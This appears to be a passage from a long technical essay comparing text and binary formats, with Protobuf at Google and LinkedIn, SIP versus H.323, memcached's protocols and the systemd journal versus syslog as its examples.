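Suppose a programmer finds the eight bytes in an old file and has no schema. Protoscope, a tool that prints Protobuf bytes as text, can still show that field 1 holds the raw value 150 and field 2 holds "Ada", because the wire types divide the message into fields. The names "id" and "name" are only in the schema, so the programmer can't tell whether 150 is a customer number, a price or a weight.

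It might not even be 150, because one wire type covers several types of field:

| Bytes | If the schema declares the field as | The value is |
|---|---|---|
| 08 96 01 | int32 | 150 |
| 08 96 01 | sint32 | 75 |
| 08 96 01 | an enum (a choice from a numbered list) | option 150 |
| 12 03 41 64 61 | string | Ada |
| 12 03 41 64 61 | a list of int32 numbers | 65, 100, 97 |

The programmer can sometimes rule out a reading. For example, field 2 can't be a nested message, because its first byte, 65 (8 × 8 + 1), would then be the tag of an eight-byte value, and only two bytes are left. A person would also guess that three bytes spelling a name are a name. That is usually a good guess, but it takes judgement, unlike decoding with the schema.

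A wrong schema can be worse than no schema. A decoder that reads the value as sint32 returns 75 without an error, because nothing in the bytes shows that the type is wrong. A similar mistake is harder to make in JSON because the sender has written out the digits and the field name.

The bytes also don't mark where a message ends. If two records arrive back to back with no separator, a Protobuf program reads them as a single record, and the second ID and name replace the first. The Protocol Buffers documentation describes this as occasionally useful for merging messages. But anyone who recovers a stream of messages also has to know how the sender marked the boundaries. gRPC, for example, puts a length in front of each message.

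If every known copy of the schema is gone, the message becomes opaque in the strict sense. People can still reconstruct much of it by comparing many messages with known facts, such as one customer's name and number. They may also find the schema inside an old program, since compiler-generated code often includes a copy. The loss is therefore less complete than with a latent message, whose numbers never had a written schema.

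### How old and new programs work together

Besides saving space, the schema helps old and new versions of programs read each other's data, which they must do because a large company can't update all its programs at once. O'Reilly's *Encoding and Evolution*, a textbook chapter on data formats, distinguishes backward compatibility, which requires new programs to read old data, from forward compatibility, which requires old programs to ignore what newer ones have added. Forward compatibility is harder because the old program's author couldn't know what would be added later.

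Suppose a programmer adds "string city = 3;" to the schema and a new program sends the value Rome. The message now ends with six more bytes, 1a 04 52 6f 6d 65. An old program's schema has no field 3, but the tag indicates that a length follows, so the program reads the 4, skips four bytes and carries on. A new program that receives an old message finds no field 3 and treats the city as missing. Programs skip unfamiliar PNG chunks and HTTP/2 frames in much the same way.

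This works only while each number keeps its meaning. If someone deletes the city field and reuses number 3 for a telephone number, a program with the new schema will read "Rome" in any older message as a telephone number. The guide *What is gRPC* from Apache APISIX, an open-source project that directs traffic between programs, therefore recommends reserving the numbers of deleted fields so that nobody can reuse them.

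Renaming a field is safer for the binary encoding, which contains no field names, though the guide warns that it breaks clients. An old program can still read the binary message after "city" becomes "town", but source code that uses the old name will no longer compile against the new schema. Programs that exchange the same record as JSON will also stop recognising the field.

JSON can also accommodate new fields, since a program can ignore names it doesn't know. A schema makes the agreement between programs explicit, and the compiler can enforce part of it. These benefits don't depend on binary encoding, so some teams write schemas for their JSON too.

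### What encoding still costs at Google

In *A Hardware Accelerator for Protocol Buffers*, Karandikar, Leary and colleagues (2021) measured how much processor time Google's data centres spent on Protobuf, which the company had used for many years. They wanted to know whether a special circuit for encoding and decoding would be worth building.

The data came from three sources. A profiler sampled machines across Google and recorded the name of each program, the function that was running and the processor cycles it used. A second tool recorded the sizes and types of fields in a random sample of messages, running on randomly chosen machines for several seconds at a time. The third source was a database of every schema in Google's code.

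Protobuf operations took 9.6% of all processor cycles in Google's fleet, so handling messages still takes processor time after a company has moved to a compact binary format. The study doesn't show how much processor time Google saved by using Protobuf, because it had no comparable fleet that used JSON.

Much of the 9.6% also has little to do with the format in which messages are sent. Programs written in C++ accounted for 88% of the Protobuf cycles. In those programs, decoding took 2.2% of Google's total cycles and encoding took 1.25%, together about two-fifths of the C++ share. Most of the rest was spent creating, copying, destroying and otherwise handling the messages in memory. A program that received JSON would have to do similar work.

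Earlier studies put the overhead at about 5% at Google in 2015 and over 6% across seven important services at Facebook in 2020. The three figures don't form a trend, since they cover different programs and may count different operations.

Most messages were tiny. About 24% took eight bytes or less, like the record with Ada, 56% took 32 bytes or less, and 93% took 512 or less. But the largest 0.08% of messages contained at least 13.7 times as many bytes as all those of eight bytes or less combined. Over 92% of all message bytes were in strings and raw byte fields. JSON would write the strings in about as many bytes, but it would need Base64 for the raw data, which adds about a third to its size. Protobuf's size advantage at Google is therefore probably large for the typical message but much smaller for the total volume.

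Small fields take up most of the processing time. More than half of all fields were varints, and a processor needs several steps to decode a varint but can copy a long string in one go. In the researchers' tests, programs handled large byte fields 100 to 500 times faster per byte than small fields. In a simulation with tests modelled on Google's workloads, the proposed circuit processed messages 3.8 times as fast as a conventional server on average. It reads and writes the same bytes as ordinary Protobuf software, so it would not change who can read the messages.

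Remote calls between programs caused a minority of the encoding and decoding work. The software that handles these calls accounted for 16.3% of decoding cycles and 35.2% of encoding cycles, and other users, such as storage systems, accounted for the rest. This matters for inspection because the sender and receiver of a live message both have the schema, but a stored record may have to remain decodable for years after the program that wrote it is gone.

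*A Cloud-Scale Characterization of Remote Procedure Calls* (Seemakhupt, Stephens and colleagues, 2023) used Google's monitoring records from December 2020 to November 2022. During that period, the number of calls per processor cycle grew by 64%, partly because each call needed less processing and partly because programmers were dividing their software into smaller services. As calls multiplied, encoding small messages efficiently became more important.

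The study also found that, on average, everything other than the receiving program's own work, including network and queueing time, made up only 2.0% of a call's total time. Encoding, encryption, compression and network software together took 0.49%. A faster format would therefore barely shorten an average call at Google, although it could save many processors. It could matter more for calls that involve little other work. In the tenth of call types with the highest overhead, the median share of time spent outside the receiving program's own work was 38%.

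### LinkedIn's move away from JSON

LinkedIn's programs communicated in JSON through Rest.li, a framework the company had written. By 2023 the company had more than 50,000 endpoints, the addresses at which one program can call another. InfoQ's *LinkedIn Adopts Protocol Buffers for Microservices Integration and Reduces Latency* (2023) reports that LinkedIn had chosen JSON because many languages supported it and people could read it. LinkedIn engineers Karthik Ramgopal and Aman Gupta found that the length of JSON messages increased network use and delay, and that encoding and decoding them took too much time.

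LinkedIn kept Rest.li and changed only the format. It already had its own schema language, so the framework used a symbol table to generate a Protobuf schema from it. Programs on LinkedIn's servers fetched the table when they needed it and kept a copy, while its websites and mobile apps came with the table built in. Decoding the traffic therefore requires the right table as well as the general rules of Protobuf.

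Throughput rose by an average of 6.25% for responses and 1.77% for requests, and latency fell by up to 60% for large messages. The 60% figure is quoted much more often than the throughput averages. *How LinkedIn Reduced Microservice Latency by 60% with Protocol Buffers* (Bhayani, 2024) presents it as LinkedIn's general improvement, but InfoQ gives it as a maximum for large messages. A gain of a few percent may still be worth the work across tens of thousands of endpoints, since one change to a shared framework brings it to all of them.

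Atlassian, which makes the project-tracking software Jira, had a similar experience when it switched cached data to Protocol Buffers. *Using Protobuf to make Jira Cloud faster* reports that the data sent from the cache shrank by about 80%. Among the slowest 1% of cases, decoding became about 33 times as fast and encoding four times as fast. Yet the total time to get the data about an issue, measured for the slowest tenth of cases, improved by only about 20%, evidently because most of that time went on other work.

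LinkedIn's developers could still get readable messages because the client chose the format. According to Bhayani, a header in each request identified the content as JSON or Protobuf, and the server picked the matching decoder. A team that ran into trouble could switch its client back to JSON by changing a setting, without releasing new code. The switch was mainly meant to make the transition safe. It also let programmers read messages from the real service, but keeping it meant maintaining both formats.

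LinkedIn then began replacing Rest.li with gRPC, which Google released in 2015. In gRPC, a programmer lists a service's functions in a schema, and the compiler generates the code that other programs use to call them. By default, gRPC sends Protobuf messages over HTTP/2. Ramgopal and Chen, two LinkedIn engineers, mention speed as a reason for the change in their conference talk *gRPC Migration Automation at LinkedIn*, but they also mention features that Rest.li lacked. Rest.li could not stream results continuously or set a deadline for a chain of calls, and it had poor support for languages other than Java.

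The main obstacle was programmers' time. Managers first rejected the project because it would have occupied developers across the company for about three years. The engineers then built tools that translated the schemas and let each service accept both kinds of call, and planned to convert 2,000 services in two to three quarters. InfoQ's *QCon London* (2024), a report on the same talk, adds that servers and their clients could switch separately. But the schemas depended on one another, so LinkedIn built a tool to work out the order in which to convert them.

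When an audience member asked whether the new arrangement had made debugging harder, Ramgopal said there had been a few incidents, but the average times to detect and repair a fault had been "largely unaffected". He gave no figures, and he was describing a system his own team had built. He explained that developers had traces, which record the path of a request through several programs, along with logs and dashboards of error rates. His team had also copied the existing alerts to the new system automatically. The engineers were mostly inspecting what the programs recorded about their messages, not the messages on the network. This works equally well with either format, but it only covers what someone decided to record.

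### Where JSON comes close

How much faster Protobuf is than JSON depends partly on the software that processes the JSON. Krebs (2017), in *Beating JSON performance with Protobuf*, tested both formats for the identity company Auth0. According to The System Design Newsletter's summary, Protobuf was six times as fast as JSON between Java and Python programs, or between two Java programs, but only 4% faster than compressed JSON between JavaScript and Java. JavaScript engines have a built-in JSON parser that their developers have tuned for years, whereas a Protobuf decoder in JavaScript runs as ordinary code.

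DZone's *Is Protobuf 5x Faster Than JSON* criticises benchmarks that use a single "medium" message, because people mean different things by "medium". It tests each type of data separately instead. It also includes Java parsers that are faster than Jackson, the usual one, though the article's author wrote one of them and tells readers not to trust its numbers. This is a better design because a test against Jackson alone can't separate the speed of JSON from the speed of the parser, which a company could replace without changing its messages.

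Compression helps mainly with long messages. In a list of a thousand people, JSON repeats "id" and "name" a thousand times, and compression replaces nearly all the repeats with short references. A single record doesn't have these repeats, and the widely used gzip format adds 18 bytes, so the 23-byte record would get longer. Most of Google's messages are in that size range. LinkedIn also wanted to save the processor time that compression takes.

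Protobuf is also slower in some situations. It puts a nested message's length before its contents, so the sender has to work out the length before sending the contents, while JSON needs only an opening brace to begin. Startin argues in *Don't Use Protobuf for Telemetry* that this makes Protobuf a poor choice for programs that report on their own performance, because they have to hold nested data in memory before sending it. A monitoring tool should disturb the program as little as possible, and a better library can't entirely remove this overhead because it comes from the format itself.

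### Getting a readable view back

Protobuf has an official text format, which programmers use for settings files and test data. In that format, the record reads:

```
id: 150
name: "Ada"
```

Protocol Buffers also has an official mapping to JSON, so a program with the schema can turn the eight bytes back into the original 23. The mapping has a few oddities, such as writing 64-bit integers as strings because JavaScript can't represent all of them exactly as numbers. Programs at the music service SoundCloud had communicated in JSON. The company's *Announcing Twinagle* describes software that let them use Twirp, a protocol in which a client can send the same request in either format. A programmer can then type a request by hand in JSON while other programs send the compact version.

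All of these views need the schema. In a company with one shared code base, it is usually in a file that everyone can open. A gRPC server can also provide its own schema through a feature called reflection. A command-line tool such as grpcurl uses this to look up the server's functions and the fields they take, converts JSON that the programmer types into a binary call, and prints the reply as JSON. This restores much of what people could do with Telnet, as long as the operator has turned reflection on.

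Reflection describes only what a running server uses now, so it can't help with a record that someone stored three versions ago. Companies often use a schema registry for that, a server that keeps every version of each schema under a number. In one common arrangement, the sender puts the number at the front of the message, and the reader looks up the matching schema. A four-byte number would make the record with Ada 50% longer, but the reader would know which version to use. Google's researchers used a similar method. Their sampler recorded where each message's schema was stored, so they could combine its data with the database of schemas.

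Without such support, tools have to guess. Ecosyste.ms' *Proto DevTools* describes a browser extension that tries to decode Protobuf traffic and produces much more readable output if the user supplies the schema. HTTP/2 headers are easier to decode because every site uses the same specification, so one version of Wireshark works for all of them. Each Protobuf service has its own schema, which an outsider may not be allowed to see.

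Engineers who have tools for reading messages don't necessarily use them. For services in production, Apache APISIX's guide recommends logging the name, result and duration of each call. Reading the content requires a tool that knows the schema and, according to the guide, an explicit decision about logging sensitive data. That decision is just as necessary with JSON, but easier to forget. A log of JSON messages may contain customers' names and addresses, which anyone who can open the log can read.

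### Why public interfaces kept JSON

Companies that use Protobuf internally often still offer JSON to outside developers. One reason is that browsers can't make ordinary gRPC calls, because code on a web page can't control HTTP/2 frames. They need a variant called gRPC-Web and a server in between to translate. Browsers and other web software can also cache ordinary HTTP responses, which saves repeated requests, but they don't cache gRPC responses by default.

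The other reason is that a company can't tell outside developers what tools to use. Within LinkedIn, one team could add a decoder to the shared framework and convert thousands of programs. An outside developer would have to get the schema, run a compiler and add a library before making the first call. With JSON, the developer can copy an example from the documentation, paste it into curl and read the response. Lear had defended text in 2013 for much the same reason, which was also why the 1972 users without a file-transfer program had needed it.

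The savings are also smaller at the edge of a company's network. One outside request can cause hundreds of internal calls, so the company benefits from the binary format many times over even if the first message is JSON. The server that receives outside requests, called a gateway, can convert between the formats. The Apache APISIX gateway stores the schema, converts incoming JSON to Protobuf and converts the reply back, so the company doesn't have to maintain a second version of the service.

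## Two cases in which text won: internet telephony and memcached

The extra bytes of text matter little to companies at public interfaces, but text has also won where message size and speed were important. Mobile networks have little radio capacity to spare, yet they set up calls with SIP, a text protocol whose main rival was binary. The developers of memcached, a server built for speed, added a binary protocol and later deprecated it in favour of text.

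### Two ways to start a call

Internet phones exchange signalling messages to dial, answer and hang up. Two standards for these messages competed in the late 1990s. The International Telecommunication Union (ITU), which standardises telephone networks, approved H.323 in 1996, and the IETF published the Session Initiation Protocol (SIP) in 1999. *A Comparison of SIP and H.323 for Internet Telephony* (Schulzrinne and Rosenberg, 1998) pointed out that calls using either standard would probably carry voice over the same separate protocol, so the choice between them would not affect sound quality.

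If Ada calls Bob with SIP, her phone sends a request like this:

```
INVITE sip:bob@example.com SIP/2.0
Via: SIP/2.0/UDP phone.example.org;branch=z9hG4bK74b
From: Ada <sip:ada@example.org>;tag=93x
To: Bob <sip:bob@example.com>
Call-ID: 7d2@phone.example.org
CSeq: 1 INVITE
Contact: <sip:ada@phone.example.org>
Max-Forwards: 70
```

The layout comes from HTTP. Via records where Bob's side should send the reply, CSeq numbers the request, and Max-Forwards limits how many servers may pass it on. After the headers, the message normally includes a short text description of the audio formats Ada's phone can use. Bob's phone replies "180 Ringing" and then, when he picks up, "200 OK", which Ada's phone confirms with ACK.

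An H.323 call can follow almost the same steps, but its messages are binary. The ITU defined their fields in ASN.1, the notation that Lear used as a warning in the HTTP/2 debate. ASN.1 describes what a message contains, and a separate set of encoding rules turns it into bytes. This definition is far simpler than anything in H.323:

```
Call ::= SEQUENCE {
  video BOOLEAN,
  lines INTEGER (0..7),
  note  IA5String OPTIONAL
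}
```

A call with video, five lines and no note takes 24 bytes in JSON, as {"video":true,"lines":5}. ASN.1's Basic Encoding Rules put a type and a length before every value, so the same message takes eight bytes. H.323 uses the Packed Encoding Rules (PER), which omit anything the receiver can work out from the message's definition. In PER, the first bit is 0 because there is no note, the second is 1 because there is video, and the next three are 101, which is 5 in binary. Three zeros fill the rest of the byte, so the whole message is one byte, 01101000.

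PER leaves out even the tags that let a programmer divide a Protobuf message into fields without its schema. *Textual vs. Binary Protocols* includes an objection from the internet engineer Christian Huitema, who said that this removed everything self-describing from the encoding and warned that any change to a specification could stop programs from understanding each other. For example, if the range of "lines" changes to 0..15, the sender uses four bits for the number and writes 01010100. A receiver with the old definition reads only the first three of those four bits and gets two lines instead of five, with no error. ASN.1 lets designers mark where later versions may add something, but they have to do so in advance.

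The savings on a real call were more modest. Nortel Networks' *A Comparison of H.323v4 and SIP* (2000), which the telephone equipment maker wrote for the mobile standards group 3GPP, gives these sizes in bytes for a call from a mobile phone to a landline:

| Step | SIP | SIP, compressed | H.323 |
|---|---|---|---|
| The caller asks for a call | 346 | 231 | 390 |
| The other phone rings | 217 | 165 | 97 |
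| Someone answers | 440 | 271 | 280 |
| The caller's phone confirms | 237 | 171 | 32 |
| Total | 1,240 | 838 | 799 |

As plain text, the SIP messages were 55% larger in total than the H.323 ones, but compression reduced the difference to 5%. The first SIP message was smaller than its H.323 counterpart even without compression. Almost half of the total difference came from the last step, in which SIP sends another full message while H.323 sends a bare acknowledgement. Nortel cautioned that few products yet supported this kind of acknowledgement.

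A protocol's design can affect message size more than its encoding does, as *Textual vs. Binary Protocols* points out. Microsoft's NetMeeting sent about 1,000 bytes to set up a call with H.323, and a roughly equivalent set of SIP messages was smaller.

### Schulzrinne's arguments for text

Henning Schulzrinne, a computer scientist at Columbia University, and Jonathan Rosenberg both helped design SIP, so their comparisons are not independent. Schulzrinne first argued that SIP was easier to develop for. Programmers practically needed a compiler to produce code for PER, and Schulzrinne knew of no free one. For SIP, they could use a language suited to text, such as Perl, or adapt existing HTTP code. Schulzrinne and Rosenberg reported that a basic SIP program was small enough for a homework assignment, and that a complete one with a graphical interface had taken two person-months.

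His second argument was that SIP is easier to debug, since a programmer can type a request by hand and read the reply. He presents this as his opinion in Columbia University's *Comparison of H.323 and SIP*. Nortel added that a text viewer can show new SIP headers immediately, while H.323's debugging tools needed an update whenever the standard changed.

The third argument was that SIP was easier to extend. By default, SIP programs ignore headers they don't recognize. If a caller needs a particular feature, it lists that feature in a header called Require, and a server that lacks it returns an error listing the features it supports. Header names are words, so a developer at another company can often guess what a new one means and support it without documentation. Schulzrinne and Rosenberg wrote that email had often been extended this way. H.323 also let manufacturers add their own data, but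 only in places the designers had set aside for it, and other manufacturers couldn't tell what the data meant.

Packetizer's *H.323 versus SIP*, a comparison on a website that defends H.323, replies that two companies may choose the same SIP header name for different purposes, whereas H.323 gives each company a unique code. Packetizer admits that the risk is small. Schulzrinne described the comparison as advertising.

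Huitema mentioned two advantages of text for the programs themselves. A phone can keep a finished text message as a template and insert only the port number that changes from call to call. A template is harder to reuse in ASN.1's basic encoding, because a longer value also changes the length of every structure around it. A program that needs only one header can also search a text message for that line, while the code from an ASN.1 compiler usually decodes the whole message into memory first.

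Much of the 1998 comparison, however, has little to do with text, because a committee could have written a text protocol just as complicated as H.323. The basic H.323 specifications filled 736 pages, against 128 for SIP and its extensions. H.323 defined hundreds of elements, while SIP had 37 headers. Two of H.323's component protocols could work together in three ways, and equipment had to support all three. Forwarding a call in H.323 involved three components.

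### The difficulty of parsing text

Tsahi Levent-Levi worked on H.323 early in his career. In BlogGeek.me's *Is the Web Finally Growing up and Going Binary?* (2015), he recalls people telling him that text made everything easier for developers. He writes that they forgot to mention how hard it is for a machine to parse text properly. In SIP, for example, a sender may write a header's name in capital or small letters, and may shorten "From" to "f". The receiving program has to recognise every variant. If two programs disagree about one, they can interpret the same message differently, as HTTP/1.1 servers have done.

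Nortel thought the binary format was harder for machines as well. It estimated that creating a message in PER could take up to five extra write operations per field, and that reading a message took about the same effort in both protocols. It also said a SIP parser could fit in fewer than 500 lines of code. But these were estimates, and Schulzrinne and Rosenberg knew of no study that had measured the processing. A 500-line parser may also work only on well-formed messages, while Levent-Levi's complaint was about handling text properly, which includes unusual and malformed input.

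SIP also became more complicated as companies used it for more than calls. Packetizer argues that telephony is a hard problem and that SIP only looked simple. *Wired for sound* (Shaham, 2009), an otherwise favourable history of SIP, partly supports this. SIP's many extensions made it harder to combine devices from different manufacturers, while the more precise H.323 specification helped manufacturers who used it achieve compatibility sooner.

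### How SIP overtook H.323

In July 1999, H.323 was so dominant that people treated its name as a synonym for internet telephony, according to *Internet Telephony Protocols* (deCarmo, 1999). TMCnet, a telecoms news site, still called it the dominant standard about three years later. But by then the network operator Level 3 had decided to support only SIP, and Microsoft had built SIP into Windows XP. Network Computing's *SIP Packs a Punch* reported in 2003 that IBM planned to use SIP in Lotus Notes, Microsoft had turned away from H.323, and new H.323 products were hard to find.

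3GPP also chose SIP, for the system that provides calls and other services on mobile networks. In its list of published comparisons, Packetizer calls Nortel's document inaccurate and blames it for 3GPP's decision. The document also caused an argument within the ITU. In the mailing-list exchange *response to open letter from Tom Taylor* (2000), Dale Skran recalls complaining at a meeting that a large submission to 3GPP had declared SIP superior, and a Nortel delegate objects that Skran, as chairman, should not have named the company. Most of Nortel's individual comparisons favoured SIP, but Nortel ended by recommending that networks support both protocols.

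Shaham considers extensibility the main reason for SIP's success. SIP's designers did not limit it to phone calls, so companies could also use it for instant messages and to show whether a contact was online. He adds that SIP was easy to program and that, by the time most operators had to choose, products from different manufacturers worked together well.

*Netheads vs. bellheads redux*, an essay on the decline of the old telephone network, finds SIP's success over H.323 surprising. H.323 had a head start and resembled the signalling that telephone companies already used, which should have made it easier for them to adopt. Yet the essay reports that carriers connect to each other through SIP, 4G phones use it to make calls, and the United States has built its system for authenticating caller numbers around it.

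Text probably helped SIP mostly by saving programmers' time. Easier programming would have led to more products, and more products would have made SIP more attractive to large companies. We can't estimate precisely how much text helped, because SIP also had a simpler design and strong backers. SIP's extensibility depended heavily on the rule that programs ignore unknown headers, and binary formats such as PNG and Protobuf have similar rules. It is clearer that larger messages did not prevent SIP from winning, even on mobile networks, where they caused the most trouble.

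### Compressing SIP for mobile phones

Hannu (2003), in *Signaling Compression (SigComp) Requirements & Assumptions*, calculated how long SIP would take to set up a call over a slow mobile connection. The example has 11 messages of 230 to 620 bytes each, and sending all 4,200 bytes at 9,600 bits per second takes 3.5 seconds. The delay on the radio link adds 0.6 seconds, because each phone or server often has to wait for an answer before it continues. Reserving radio capacity takes more time. Hannu also cites an estimate that the complete setup would take 7.9 seconds with SIP, compared with 3.6 seconds for an ordinary GSM call.

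Hannu, an engineer at Ericsson, considered several remedies. Giving each caller a faster connection would mean each cell could serve fewer callers. Sending several messages without waiting for answers would require changing SIP, and removing fields would lose information that the other end might need. Compression avoided these problems. It worked beneath SIP, so the programs at both ends could still exchange ordinary SIP messages.

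He required that the decompressed message match the original bit for bit, and that losing one message not prevent the receiver from decompressing later ones. SIP often runs over UDP, which can lose messages or deliver them out of order. HPACK can rely more heavily on earlier messages because HTTP/2 runs over TCP.

The IETF's *Signaling Compression (SigComp)* describes the resulting lossless compression method. The sender can choose the compression algorithm because it can send the receiver the matching decompression program, as code for a small virtual machine. A standard dictionary of common SIP phrases helps compress the first message, which has no earlier text to refer back to.

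Packetizer describes the dictionary as part of an effort to encode SIP in binary, and takes this as evidence that text was poorly suited to slow networks. That is fair for the radio link. People can't read a SigComp message directly, and the receiver may need the dictionary and stored state to decode it. But a programmer can read the original text before the phone compresses it or after the server at the other end of the link restores it. Nortel had likewise recommended shortening messages only on the radio link.

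Designers can therefore compress a text format where bandwidth is scarce and keep sending it as plain text in the rest of the network. Compression reduces only the size of the messages, however. The phone and the server have to do extra processing, and the restored text is as hard to parse as before.

### memcached's three protocols

memcached is a cache server. It keeps data in memory so that a website doesn't have to ask its database for the same thing repeatedly. A program stores each value under a key and later uses the key to look it up. Programmers originally wrote memcached to speed up the blogging site LiveJournal. It does so little work for each lookup that the cost of the protocol matters more than in most software.

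Its first protocol was text, and a program could look up the key "Hello" by sending "get Hello". The binary protocol followed in 2008. Every binary message starts with a 24-byte header, which memcached's *Binary Protocol* illustrates with the same lookup:

| Header field | Bytes | Value |
|---|---|---|
| Marker for a request | 1 | 128 |
| Command | 1 | 0 (get) |
| Length of the key | 2 | 5 |
| Length of extra data | 1 | 0 |
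| Data type, reserved for future use | 1 | 0 |
| Partition of the cache | 2 | 0 |
| Length of everything after the header | 4 | 5 |
| Label for the server to copy into its reply | 4 | 0 |
| Version number of the stored value | 8 | 0 |

The five letters of "Hello" follow, so the request takes 29 bytes. Of the header's 24 bytes, 21 are zero, mostly because this request doesn't use the fields they belong to. The reply takes 33 bytes: another 24-byte header, four bytes for the client flags (a number the client stored with the value), and the value "World".

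In 2019, the developers introduced a second text protocol, called meta. Its command for a lookup is "mg", short for meta get, and single letters tell the server what to return. The first line below is a request for the client flags (f), the version number (c) and the value (v), and the other two are the reply:

```
mg Hello f c v
VA 5 f3735928559 c1
World
```

"VA 5" means that a five-byte value follows. The long number is the same client flags as in the binary example, written in decimal. Including the two invisible characters at the end of each line, the three protocols need these numbers of bytes for the lookup:

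| Protocol | Request | Reply | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original text, with flags and version | 12 | 40 | 52 |
| Binary | 29 | 33 | 62 |
| Meta, with flags and version | 16 | 28 | 44 |
| Meta, value only | 12 | 13 | 25 |

Both text protocols are smaller than the binary one here, just as Raymond's 300 was shorter as text. A fixed-size binary field takes the same space however small its value, while text uses only as many digits as it needs. The advantage disappears if the numbers are long enough. The version number always takes eight bytes in binary, but it can take up to 20 digits in text. At that length, the meta lookup with flags and version would take 63 bytes, one more than the binary lookup.

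The difference is larger when a key is missing from the cache. The binary server returns 33 bytes, including the English words "Not found", while the meta server returns four bytes, "EN" and a line ending. Programs also often request many keys at once, and the original text protocol is the most compact for these requests. It can request 100 five-letter keys in a single 605-byte command, because each extra key adds only itself and a space. The binary protocol repeats the header for every key and needs 2,900 bytes. The meta protocol repeats its command for every key and needs about 1,600 bytes.

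A better binary design could have been smaller still. *ProtocolV3*, an old proposal that memcached did not adopt, kept the binary format but made most header fields optional, with a byte to show which ones were present. Under it, the shortest "get" command would take six bytes, and the request for "Hello" would take 10, two fewer than the shortest meta version. The existing binary protocol was inefficient because its header reserved space for every field, even those a message didn't need.

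### Why the project deprecated its binary protocol

memcached's *Protocols* gives wire efficiency as only one of several reasons. It says that poor efficiency kept large users from adopting the binary protocol. The list also includes security problems, limited features, poor extensibility and the difficulty of writing client software. The protocol's login method, SASL, rarely worked and caused many requests for support. This is the project's own summary, and it comes without measurements. The byte counts support its claim about size, but they don't show which protocol takes less processor time.

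The command codes help explain why the binary protocol was hard to extend. A simple lookup has four codes because a client can ask the server to stay silent when the key is missing, to return the key with the value, to do both, or to do neither. Another yes-or-no option added in the same way would double that to eight. In the meta protocol, each option is a letter that clients can combine with others, so a new option needs only a new letter.

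Developers used this to address a common problem in caches. When a popular item expires, hundreds of programs may request it from the database at once. In an example from memcached's *Meta Text Protocol*, a client adds "N30" to its lookup. If the item is missing, the server creates an empty placeholder that lasts 30 seconds and includes the letter W in its reply to tell the first client to fetch the data. Later clients get the letter Z, which means that another client is already fetching it. A binary format could also have had optional flags, as the old proposal did, so the improvement came more from the design of the commands than from the use of text.

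Text still has drawbacks. A key that contains arbitrary binary data must be encoded in Base64, which makes it longer. Values don't have this problem, because the server sends their length first and then the unchanged bytes. The protocol is also less readable than "text protocol" suggests. A programmer can type "mg Hello f c v" into Telnet and see the reply at once, but a newcomer has to look up what the letters mean.

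## System logs: plain text, the systemd journal and compressed logs

Programs read nearly all the messages that phones and cache servers exchange, and people look at them only when something has gone wrong. A log is a program's record of its own actions and errors, written for people to read. Administrators use logs to find out why a machine failed or how an intruder got in, so ease of reading should matter more for logs than for most messages. Yet many Linux machines now keep their system log in a binary file, and some companies store logs in a compressed form that no text viewer can display.

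### What a syslog line leaves out

Syslog was the usual way to log on Unix and Linux for decades. Linux Magazine's *Advanced logging with the systemd journal* traces it to the early 1980s, when Eric Allman wrote it for the mail program Sendmail. Programs send their messages to a background program, which adds each one to a text file. If a user called harald logs in to a machine called waldi, the file might gain this line:

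```
Nov 18 17:13:02 waldi systemd-logind[4711]: User harald logged in
```

The line contains the time, the machine, the program, its process number and whatever text the programmer chose. An administrator can read it in any text viewer or find it with grep, the standard Unix tool for searching text.

In November 2011, Lennart Poettering and Kay Sievers announced a replacement for syslog as part of systemd, the software that starts and supervises other programs on many Linux systems. The systemd document *Introducing the Journal* lists 14 faults in syslog. For example, the message text has no fields, so a program that counts logins has to look for a pattern, such as any word between "User" and "logged in", and the pattern fails if a developer rewords the message. Senders also supply their own names and process numbers, which syslog doesn't check, so any program on the machine can log messages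 under the web server's name.

Searching is also slow because the file has no index, so a tool has to read every line to find everything that one process logged. Syslog can't hold binary data, such as the health report from a failing disk. Unix also keeps some events, including logins, in separate files, which can make it hard to work out the order of events.

### How the journal stores an entry

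The replacement, called the journal, records the same login as a set of named fields. This is a shortened version of the developers' own example:

```
MESSAGE=User harald logged in
PRIORITY=6
LOGIN_USER=500
_PID=4711
_HOSTNAME=waldi
_EXE=/lib/systemd/systemd-logind
```

The program that handles logins supplies the first three fields, and the journal adds those that begin with an underscore. The journal gets the sender's identity from the Linux kernel, so the sender can't fake it. Developers can also give each kind of message a random 128-bit identifier, so a search for logins by identifier still works after someone rewords or translates the message.

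The fields have names, but most have no types. The user number 500 is stored as three characters, as it would be in a text file. The file is binary mainly because of the structure around the values. systemd's *Journal File Format* describes this structure as a series of objects. A data object holds one field, such as `_HOSTNAME=waldi`, and many entries can share it. An entry object holds the time and the positions of the entry's fields within the file. Sharing data objects saves space in much the same way as HPACK's references to stored headers.

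The structure also makes searches fast. To find everything that process 4711 logged, a program runs `_PID=4711` through a hash function, which turns the text into a number. It uses that number to look up the position of the data object in a table. The data object leads to a list of the entries that use it, so the program can skip all the others. To find a moment in a sorted list of 10 million entries, the program can keep halving the list, which takes about 24 steps, while a search of a text file may have to read all 10 million lines. The developers wanted the command that shows a service's status to include the service's last ten or so log messages, which they considered too slow and unreliable with syslog.

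Some of the developers' other goals didn't require a binary file. A syslog program could write a verified process number into an ordinary line. They also wanted to expose tampering, because intruders often edit logs to hide their tracks. They planned to give each entry a hash that depended on the previous one, so that a changed entry would no longer match the hashes after it. This works only if the administrator regularly saves the latest hash somewhere the intruder can't reach. One reader commenting on *The Journal* (2011), a report on the Linux news site LWN, pointed out that syslog could add the same kind of hash to the end of each line. He had started writing the code three years earlier. The case for a binary format therefore rested mainly on the index, the shared fields and the binary attachments.

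### The objections and what happened to them

Another LWN reader complained that the journal replaced text files with an undocumented binary format that only one tool could read. This was a fair summary, since the developers had said that they didn't intend to standardise the format, might change it whenever they saw fit and didn't want other software to read the files directly. In *The journald design is horrible to the point of useless*, josh (2011) replied to a critic that one shared library was better than many programmers each writing their own parser, usually badly. Web servers interpret HTTP/1.1 in different ways, which supports this argument.

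Poettering published a description of the journal file format in October 2012. It told programmers to check every position in a file before using it, but Patrakov (2012), in *Journal File Format Documentation*, worried that it didn't specify what would happen if a program read a manipulated file. systemd's current description still treats the code as authoritative where the two disagree. However, programmers now have at least one independent alternative, Kaitai Struct's *systemd journal file*, a specification from which they can generate a reader in several languages.

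LWN's readers also feared that old logs would become unreadable after an upgrade. One of them overstated the case for text by calling it universally compatible with older and newer software, since the programs that search text depend on its exact layout. For example, Debian's *Issues to be aware of for bookworm*, the upgrade notes for version 12 of the Linux distribution, warned that administrators might have to update the patterns they had written to search the logs of the syslog program rsyslog, which had started to write more precise timestamps.

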